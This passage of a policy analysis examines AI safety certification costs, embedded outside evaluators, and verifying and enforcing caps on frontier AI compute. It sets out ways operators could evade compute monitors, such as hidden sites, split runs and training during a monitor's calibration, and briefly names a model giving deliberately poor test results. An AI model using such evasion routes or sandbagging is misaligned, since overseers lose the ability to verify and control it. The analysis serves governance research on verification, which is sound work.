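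Supporters of these rules reply that the duties apply only to the largest developers. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies its main duties only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. At Grok 4's price per operation, a run of that size costs about $98 million, so a developer with $50 million to spend on training could not reach the threshold. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, the run will cost about $44 million after two years, but the revenue test would still exempt most start-ups. Illinois's SB 315 similarly applies a size threshold to outside audits.

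This answers the claim that the rules will prevent start-ups from forming, but it does less for a company that has begun to threaten the leaders. If the company's revenue passes $500 million and it then owes the full $20 million, it will spend about 4 per cent of its revenue on certification. A company with healthy profits would find that a nuisance, but it would be a serious burden for one that is losing money to grow. Customers may also insist that exempt companies get a certificate anyway, just as employers ask for degrees that no law requires.

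The American Conservative gives a historical reason for doubt. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations to keep prices high, limited to firms with at least 50 employees. The comparison is weaker for audits than for a shared limit on pace, because an audit does not set companies' output or prices. But Swope's plan shows that large firms can still collude under a threshold that spares small ones.

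### Ways to reduce the burden

The table compares several arrangements for three developers, two with training budgets of $1 billion and one with $50 million. Each certification costs $20 million, and the percentages are shares of the training budget.

| Arrangement | Each large developer pays | The small developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys their own certification | $20 million (2%) | $20 million (40%) |
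| Three governments each require their own | $60 million (6%) | $60 million (120%) |
| The small developer is exempt | $20 million (2%) | Nothing |
| Everyone pays the same percentage into a shared fund | $29.3 million (2.9%) | $1.5 million (2.9%) |

An exemption costs the small developer the least, but it leaves that developer's models unexamined, and they may be dangerous. A shared fund lets evaluators examine every developer's models. The large developers pay about 50% more, and they may resist because some of that money helps a competitor. A fund would also make evaluators more independent, provided that someone other than the developers chooses them. Governments could pay instead, but taxpayers would then cover costs created by the companies' products.

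Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the others' certificates, which brings the second row of the table back to the first. But developers will go to whichever government requires the least, so the governments need to agree on minimum requirements first.

A common set of tests would save each developer and government from designing its own and make results easier to compare. The tests cost least when a computer can mark the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a mathematics project, First Proof, in which a pool of thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions. People would have to repeat that work for every new system. But if every developer takes the same tests, any danger the tests miss will go unnoticed everywhere, and developers will learn to do well on the tests. Evaluators can reduce both problems by keeping some tests secret and replacing them often, though this reduces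 the saving.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Private certifiers might keep prices down by competing for customers, but they might also compete by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks whose securities they rated chose and paid them. Legal protection gives developers more reason to seek a lenient certifier, since the certificate then saves them money in court. Amodei's plan avoids that incentive because, according to InfoCom, companies would remain liable for harm even if they had met every safety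 requirement.

A government could also limit the costs that regulators add. From 2011, British ministers had to offset the cost of each new regulation on business by removing others of equal cost. An AI regulator could similarly have a fixed limit on the testing costs it imposes on each developer, and drop an outdated test whenever it adds a new one. Many saturated tests could be dropped without loss. Staying within the limit would be harder if a new danger appeared while every existing test was still useful.

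### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and study its training process as well as its finished models. He cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for other companies.

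The best-known figure for the cost of embedded evaluation, $1 billion over five years, comes from Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least that much in building capacity for this kind of work. Half of the money is therefore Accenture's own, and Accenture may use what it builds to evaluate other developers. The American Conservative's claim that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion to evaluate it is thus misleading. Anthropic does pay for Accenture's work on its models for now, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, but wants governments or a pooled fund to pay in the long term.

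Accenture has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a business group built around its Claude models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use them. An evaluator that sells services based on a model could lose business if it finds the model unsafe.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, says that it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative objects that METR's funders include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR has still criticised the company. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had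 not adequately supported this claim.

In October 2026 six METR employees received Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can remove information in a few categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

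These terms followed hard bargaining. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies still choose their own evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, reviews only one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

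If each of the six METR evaluators costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, the team costs $3 million. That would be 0.3 per cent of a $1 billion training budget and 6 per cent of a $50 million one. A smaller developer could reduce the cost by sharing a team with others or by having a narrow review like SecureBio's, as long as the reviewers were free to publish. Access to staff and records may reveal more than another expensive test, since evaluators can ask why a model failed or how many times the developer ran the test.

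### Competition over safety

Some escalation in evaluation and certification may be worth having. Amodei argues that companies can compete to be safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a developer that pays for a better audit puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, and the public gains from each step.

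His evidence is anecdotal and comes from someone with an interest in the result. thezvi thinks the effects are usually good, but notes that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters. He also has a more basic objection, which is that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay in a position to influence its rivals, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

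Safety credentials can also become mere signals, like education in Spence's model. If two audits distinguished careful developers from careless ones equally well and one cost twice as much, the more expensive audit would give customers no additional information. But an audit can also lead a developer to fix a fault, and then the extra money pays for safety as well as information.

A ceiling on the safety measures regulators may require can do harm that a floor, which leaves developers free to compete above it, would not. A careful developer can still exceed the ceiling, but nobody can make its careless rivals do the same. If legislators had fixed the list of requirements before the summer of 2026, they would probably have left out embedded evaluators, which Amodei proposed only after the attack on Hugging Face.

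InfoCom reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. That protects the public if Congress sets the minimum too low, but it could leave developers with many overlapping audits. Congress could remove most of the duplication by requiring states to accept a federal audit for the dangers it covers, while letting them require tests for others.

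## Checking that a cap is being kept

A company that suspects its rivals of breaking a cap has much the same reason to race as it had before the cap. Governments are in the same position, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying.

Checking starts with a company declaring facts such as how many chips it has and what share of them it uses for capabilities R&D. An inspector then gathers evidence that does not depend on the company's word, compares it with the declaration, and estimates how much could still be wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says auditors must confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the company says and that the company is not using any others.

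Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and uses 15,000 of them for capabilities R&D, exactly at a 15 per cent cap. If it also has 10,000 undeclared chips, all doing capabilities work, the true share is 25,000 out of 110,000, or about 23 per cent. The company would be well over the limit even if everything in its declaration were accurate. Lifland argues that nearly every restriction short of switching off the chips requires checking both how declared chips are used and whether there are undeclared ones. Even a waiting period before a new model is allowed to help with research is easy to break on unmonitored chips.

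### A company's compute accounts

Larsen and Dean set out a procedure for producing the audited reports they propose, known as verified compute allocation disclosures.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, including the chip type, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also records the code, the datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started, so that an auditor can trace a chain of automated experiments back to its origin. For jobs that serve customers, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether any of the output was later used for training.

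It then converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an H100. The conversion ratio can determine whether a company is under the cap. For example, a company might use 100,000 hours on new chips for capabilities R&D and 1.4 million hours on H100s for everything else. Capabilities R&D would then take 15.2 per cent of the total if a new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, but 12.5 per cent if it counts as 2. A chip's advantage may vary from task to task, so there may be no single correct ratio. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the ratios they use.

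Next, AI systems and people classify each job as capabilities work or something else. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips, faulty chips and new racks not yet running.

The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 per cent of the compute used by such projects should have been counted as capabilities R&D, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one misclassified project. If the share is only 2 per cent, the chance is 45 per cent. Even when the sample includes a misclassified project, someone has to recognise from the description that it is capabilities work.

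Finally, the auditor checks the disclosure against the records, because outsiders can currently confirm little from what developers publish. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in public documents from 12 model developers and found that only 21 per cent could be verified directly from the information released with them. A bare statement that a company uses 15 per cent of its compute for capabilities R&D would be no easier to confirm.

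A company can misreport by failing to declare compute, doing work on another company's compute, or labelling capabilities work as something else. Larsen and Dean point out that the last two can happen without deliberate deception, as when staff under pressure to meet a target keep settling doubtful cases in the company's favour. They want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither of these things, in a document that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later use financial disclosures. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check their staff more carefully.

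Even so, Larsen and Dean think this basic procedure would fail under the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent under that pressure. The effect on a 15 per cent cap depends on what the 6 per cent is a share of. The table shows two possibilities, and its last column assumes that a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

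| Basis of the 6% error | Highest true share if the company reports 15% | Reported share needed to guarantee 15% | Growth in compute that the excess equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's total compute | 21% | 9% | 4.4 months |
| The compute it reports as capabilities R&D | 15.9% | 14.1% | 3 weeks |

A regulator would therefore have to specify what the error is a percentage of, as well as its size. Even on the less favourable basis, a company using 21 per cent of its compute for capabilities R&D would be far below the 64 per cent in Larsen and Dean's example of a company without a cap. But the 6 per cent is their estimate for a proposed system, not the result of auditing a real company.

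### Finding the chips

Between states, the harder task is making sure there are no undeclared chips. New chips are the easiest to track because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A registry could give each chip an identity at the factory and record every transfer until the chip is destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks engineers could build such a registry without fundamental research.

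A new registry would not cover the chips that companies have already bought. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Locating the chips is a separate problem. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house them for only 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large sites.

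Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of its size. One researcher's image classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, though the sample included only four smaller ones. The table shows how long hidden sites of three sizes would take to reach different limits on training compute, with their chips running at full speed.

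| H100s at the site | Appearance from above | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Unusual cooling equipment | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | Similar cooling to a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 3.2 years | 320 years |

A high cap is much easier to check than a low one. A country would need about 32,000 H100s to secretly complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, but only 32 for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, so even a high cap would not guarantee detection. The state could also spread the work over several smaller sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different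 continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds.

People who work on a secret project may reveal what satellites miss. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering the most effective ways to detect such projects. He suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a government's own project would be more dangerous, so he also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

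### Export controls as a first step

The United States already tracks some chips to keep them from China. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the country to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which confirms the identity and location of chips. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles* reports that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, and that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers that fail to comply.

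A chip can also prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a trusted server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply together take no more than 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant but cannot make it arrive sooner. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

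However, a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. When the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying its best chips, data centres in nearby countries bought them and rented computing time to those companies, according to Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026). An American rule issued in November 2026 tries to close this gap. It requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A data centre also comes under suspicion if its operator will not answer questions about its customers. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calls the rule a landmark but doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce it.

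The resulting records could help check a cap on very large training runs. They would help little with MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since 760 H100s at full speed could reach it in 15 days.

### Watching the chips at work

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what its chips are doing. They can already visit it, but visits take a lot of labour and leave the site unchecked in between. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from measurements such as power use and network traffic, and Ansari cites a study in which it was right 95 per cent of the time. But nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work. An operator can also split a training run between cloud companies, so a model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP could appear in their records as 58 separate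 jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether disguised training could be detected. He measured the electric current going into a chip with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable, and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and answering queries. He then fitted a statistical model to the permitted activities only (idling and answering queries) so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of training, including those hidden by five methods of evasion. When training alternated with permitted work, a continuous monitor caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

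At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though the rate is imprecise because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could ignore most false alarms by responding only when many chips raise alarms together, as they would in a large training run. A more serious weakness is that the monitor has to learn from a recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training while raising no alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. The method also distinguishes training from answering queries, which would not be enough for a cap that counts reinforcement learning, because much of that work resembles answering customers' queries.

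Other proposals would put the checks inside the chip. A built-in meter could count operations and report the total, and a secure area of the chip could confirm which program had run. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use, and the table lists the main ones. Some appear more than once in his full list because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
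|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, site inspections, rough monitoring of power use, analysis of trade data |
| Needs engineering | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers, workload recognition that resists evasion |
| Needs research and development | Meters on chips, secure reports of what a chip has run, proof of how a developer trained a model, off switches |
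| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several governments' cryptographic approval |

The mechanisms a treaty would most need are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop secure hardware, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. If they started at the end of 2026, the hardware would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Other countries may have learned to make advanced chips by then, which would make it harder to require the new hardware everywhere.

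Ansari suggests holding the hardware to the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which allows that tampering may be possible but requires that it leave evidence. A state with a good laboratory could alter a few chips by hand, but hardly thousands. He is more worried that a state might insert a hidden flaw at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if countries agreed to stop training today, they would probably have to shut data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly treat a complete shutdown as a last resort, which is possible because inspectors can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. They do not examine whether the owners would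 accept the commercial loss.

### Limits on research

Research is the hardest activity to check because much of it needs few chips. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in a day and a half. Even MIRI's draft agreement would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

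Small experiments aren't always enough, however, because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and several of the most important advances help only at large scale. A secret group would therefore need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked, and more still to build a powerful model from them. Inspectors could examine the code of every large training run at monitored sites and ask where any unfamiliar method came from. This would make a secretly developed method difficult to use on the largest clusters, though it would not stop a group from inventing one.

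Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support limits on research, many of which deal with people. Inspectors could interview researchers, review their plans in advance and ask several employees from different departments to sign statements that no forbidden work is going on. Full-time auditors could work inside the main companies, as American regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read all of a company's code and alert inspectors only when something looked forbidden. Interviews and signed statements need little preparation, but a well-organised secret project could easily defeat the statements.

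He also expects that making the research a crime would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, although he calls this speculative. As a rough guide, suppose that the yearly increase in the logarithm of training efficiency is proportional to research effort. With effort at a tenth of its old level, efficiency would grow by about 12 per cent a year instead of tripling, and a cap on training compute would have to fall by about a tenth each year rather than by two-thirds. Progress might slow less than this, because the people who ignored the ban could be unusually capable.

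These methods weaken if AI systems take over the research. At present, a secret project needs chips and people with rare skills, any of whom might report it. A project run by AI systems could do without most of those people, and copying a system is much easier than recruiting a scientist. But governments can monitor AI systems closely without raising many of the legal and moral objections that apply to monitoring people.

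Those objections to limits on research are serious. Scher warns that governments could use the same powers to suppress legitimate science or political opponents. But a cap that delays training runs without limiting research is also dangerous. Lifland argues that unused improvements would pile up and could produce a sudden burst of progress once someone approved the next run.

The table compares the main kinds of cap.

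| What the cap limits | Main evidence | Main way to escape notice | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Registries, factory records, satellites | Small or disguised sites | Fairly easy for large numbers, hard for a few racks |
| Size of training runs | Inspections, job logs, power measurements | Hidden sites or divided runs | Easier at 10²⁷ FLOP than at 10²⁴ |
| Share of compute for capabilities R&D | Company logs and outside audit | Misclassified work or another company's chips | Depends on access to the company's records |
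| Research methods | Interviews, code review, whistleblowers | Small experiments or AI researchers | Hardest |
| Capability | Tests of the model | An undisclosed model or deliberately poor results | Possible only with access to the model |

Capability tests can support the other checks. If a model is much better than its declared training should allow, the developer may have used hidden compute or a forbidden method. Scher treats this as a reason to investigate rather than proof, because capability is hard to predict from training.

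### Secrets and inspection

An inspector who can tell whether a party is cheating may also learn things that would help its rivals. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom limit their weapons mainly because of this problem. An agreement has to let each side see enough to catch violations, but not so much that it gains a military advantage. Sometimes no amount of access meets both conditions, and the states keep arming even though both would prefer a limit they could trust.

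Checking a cap on battleships gave away fewer secrets, because an attaché could see a ship in a shipyard without learning much about how to build one. Counting AI chips also reveals little about how to make them, although an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose what to bomb or hack. Checking a training run or a research project reveals much more. The logs that Larsen and Dean propose would record a company's code and datasets, and under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve the other country's larger runs. Scher notes that an important method may be a small piece of knowledge, which an inspector could remember. The side with the better methods has more to lose from such checks, so it may prefer a cap on chips even if a cap on research would slow progress more.

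Companies have similar worries within a single country. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists trade secrets among the legal risks that developers would have to manage if they agreed to slow down together. Customers also have secrets, and some pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations. Auditors would have no transcripts of that work to read, so someone would have to classify it from other information.

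Several technical methods would let inspectors check a fact without seeing all the information behind it. Kimpson's coil measures power without reading code or data, though a detailed measurement can still leak information. A chip's secure area could certify that a run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. Ansari reports that current versions work on only one chip at a time, while a frontier run uses thousands. He also reports that Nvidia has suggested its next generation will support more chips at once.

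Inspectors could also check a sample of the training itself. The developer regularly saves copies of the model during training and gives the inspectors a hash of each, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the copy. Inspectors later choose a stretch of the run and repeat it on computers that both sides trust, to see whether it produces the next copy. The developer's data would have to enter those computers, so both sides would need to be confident that only the result of the check could leave them. A purely mathematical proof would avoid this, but it takes far too much computation for a large model.

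*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, puts AI users' privacy first among the properties of its design. The design is still open for criticism on paper, and laboratory attempts to break the system would come later. Ansari thinks better engineering can't entirely remove the conflict between perfect privacy and perfect verification.

All of these methods protect secrets at sites that a country has declared. To look for undeclared sites, foreign inspectors might have to enter military bases or intelligence buildings, where the host has secrets that have nothing to do with AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse, but no country has ever used this right.

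## Making compliance worthwhile

Catching a competitor that breaks a cap achieves little unless the competitor ends up worse off for cheating. The contest between four equal rivals shows how large the loss has to be. With a prize of 100 and a cap of 5, each rival keeps 20 on average. If one cheats in secret while the other three comply, it does best by spending 23.7, the point at which another unit of effort adds 1 to its expected prize. It then wins 61 per cent of the time and keeps 37.5 on average, 17.5 more than by complying. The other three keep 7.9 each.

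Now suppose that the rivals compete in round after round, and that once they discover cheating they abandon the cap for good, leaving each with only 6.25 a round. Let d be the value a rival places now on receiving 1 in the next round. Complying for ever is worth 20/(1 − d), while cheating is worth 37.5 + 6.25d/(1 − d), so complying is better if d is at least 0.56. If discovery takes two rounds, the cheat collects 37.5 twice and d must be at least 0.75. If it takes four, d must be at least 0.87, so slow inspection works only when the rivals are very patient.

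Each honest rival would also lose 13.75 a round if the agreement ended for good, so the cheat may expect them to relent. A threat to suspend the cap for a while would be more believable. One round is too short to deter cheating, because the cheat loses at most 13.75, but two rounds are enough if d is at least 0.74.

A fine can deter cheating even if there is no next round. If inspectors catch half of all cheats and a cheat keeps its winnings, the fine must exceed 35, the 17.5 gained by cheating divided by the chance of detection. If they catch only one in ten, it must exceed 175, more than the prize.

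### A race that may end before the punishment

Two features of AI change these calculations. First, a temporary lead may be decisive, for instance if the leader's models speed up its research so much that nobody can catch up. The threat of later punishment then does little to deter cheating. If each rival values the next round at 0.9, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the present round settles the contest, the next round is worth only 0.54 and cheating becomes the better choice. Second, fear of a shared disaster discourages cheating. If cheating adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which the cheat would lose 200, the expected loss of 20 outweighs the gain, even without a penalty.

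Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, combine these two effects in a model of two countries. The three work at RAND, an American policy research organisation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economically or militarily important tasks. Each government chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If both choose the same pace, their chances are equal. If either accelerates, both lose c, which accounts for misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

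The table uses invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x.

| Choices | Payoffs if c is 10 | Payoffs if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 66 for the faster, 34 for the slower | 46 for the faster, 14 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. When c is 30, a country that accelerates alone does worse than it would under joint restraint, so neither has a reason to abandon it. The threshold for c is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 16 here, which is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by what coming first is worth.

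Even a very large c does not rule out a race, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too. This assumes that a single accelerating country creates all of the risk. If a second accelerating country added more than 16 to the cost, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated.

In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and if either accelerates, both do so from then on. With c at 10 and no difference in earnings before AGI arrives, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5 per cent. A country that cheats has the advantage for only one round, then faces the danger of an open race until AGI arrives. If a round is the time needed to detect cheating, slower detection makes AGI more likely to arrive before the other country can respond.

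Accelerating may also earn a country money before AGI arrives, through better products. If it brings in an extra 2 each round, restraint holds only when the chance of AGI arriving is between 25 and 50 per cent a round. Above that range a quick win is too tempting, and below it the lost earnings add up over too many rounds.

The model assumes that the two governments have the same stakes, see the same risks and control their companies. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may judge the same evidence differently. If one government estimates c at 30 and the other at 10, the second accelerates, which gives the first reason to follow. Evidence that convinces both governments of the danger could therefore strengthen a cap more than a heavier penalty would. Each government would also have to know that the other was convinced.

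### Penalties and whether anyone would impose them

Fines are the easiest penalty to calculate, but they may be too small to matter to a frontier developer. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A fine of $1 billion would be about 1.2 per cent of that. A larger fine might bankrupt a struggling company before it paid. A fine can also leave the offender with the prize, as when Red Bull was fined in Formula One but its driver kept the championship. Developers could instead deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they cheated, so that nobody would have to collect a fine. But this would not deter cheating if the prize were worth more than any deposit they would agree to. No authority can fine the United States or China.

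Losing access to chips or rented computing power would hurt a developer more, since its rivals keep adding both. But a company can keep using the chips it owns, so the penalty slows its growth without reducing its existing stock. Cutting off supply also costs the supplier sales and can disrupt other negotiations. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that President Trump delayed tougher chip limits before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in November, and suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years.

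The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to threaten China with. It could offer to supply chips in return for compliance, but Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, which would rule out that reward.

A regulator could also block a model's release, which would take away the revenue that would have paid for its training and require no action abroad. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's framework would let regulators block internal training and use as well. The threat is least believable for the most valuable models, because businesses will want them and the government may want them for its armed forces or intelligence agencies.

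Scher and colleagues suggest that countries refusing to join MIRI's proposed agreement face economic sanctions, visa bans and export limits on chips and chipmaking supplies. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure. Few small countries could withstand such penalties if the United States and China imposed them together. Sanctions between those two would be much less credible, because both want to protect their trade. They have agreed on a framework for $30 billion in tariff reductions and a trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times.

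As a last resort, MIRI's coalition would disrupt a project that was heading for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on a similar threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but without a treaty. They argue that any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

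Unlike the other penalties, sabotage can stop a project before its lead becomes decisive. But the attacker must know where the project is and how far it has got, which the developer can try to hide, and must accept the risk of retaliation. A threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country may not be believable, and if it is, a false alarm could start a war.

### Getting enough competitors to join

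The calculations so far cover the case where all four rivals accept the cap. The table shows what each rival would keep if some stayed out and chose the level of spending that was best for them, while the members stuck to 5.

| Rivals under the cap | Each member keeps | Each outsider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | |
| 3 | 7.9 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 17.2 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| None | | 6.25 |

If three members join the cap, they are better off than they would be without one, though the outsider gains far more. If only two join, they are worse off. Whatever the number of members, a member can gain by leaving if the others stay, so an agreement that members are free to leave would unravel.

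A clause that makes the cap binding only once all four rivals have joined gives each rival a reason to join. One that refuses gets 6.25, because there is no agreement to take advantage of, while one that joins gets 20. But the other three would rather go ahead without the fourth and get 7.9 each than give up on the cap, so a rival that expects them to do so may hold out for 37.5. The clause also doesn't prevent signatories from cheating secretly.

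In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett called an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. His central finding was that many countries will join such an agreement only when full cooperation would achieve little more than they achieve separately.

A simple version of his model shows why. Suppose that each of ten countries can cut pollution, that every unit cut is worth 1 to each of them, and that cutting q units costs the country doing it q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. Members of an agreement with k countries count the benefit to one another, so each cuts k units. With three members, each gets 11.5 and would get the same by leaving, so none has a reason to leave. With four, each gets 14 but could get 15.5 by leaving. The agreement therefore stops at three members, who each get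 only slightly more than the 9.5 they would get with no agreement. If all ten countries cooperated, each would get 50.

Treaties that take effect only once enough countries join have worked in practice. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. It also restricted members' trade in the chemicals with non-members, which made staying out less attractive. An AI agreement could similarly take effect only once its members together held a certain share of the world's advanced chips, since counting countries alone would give a state with no chips as much weight as the United States.

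Barrett's result is less discouraging for AI at first, because two countries are home to most frontier developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two countries could therefore gain useful time, which they would need to use to bring others into the agreement.

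### What China would do if America slowed down

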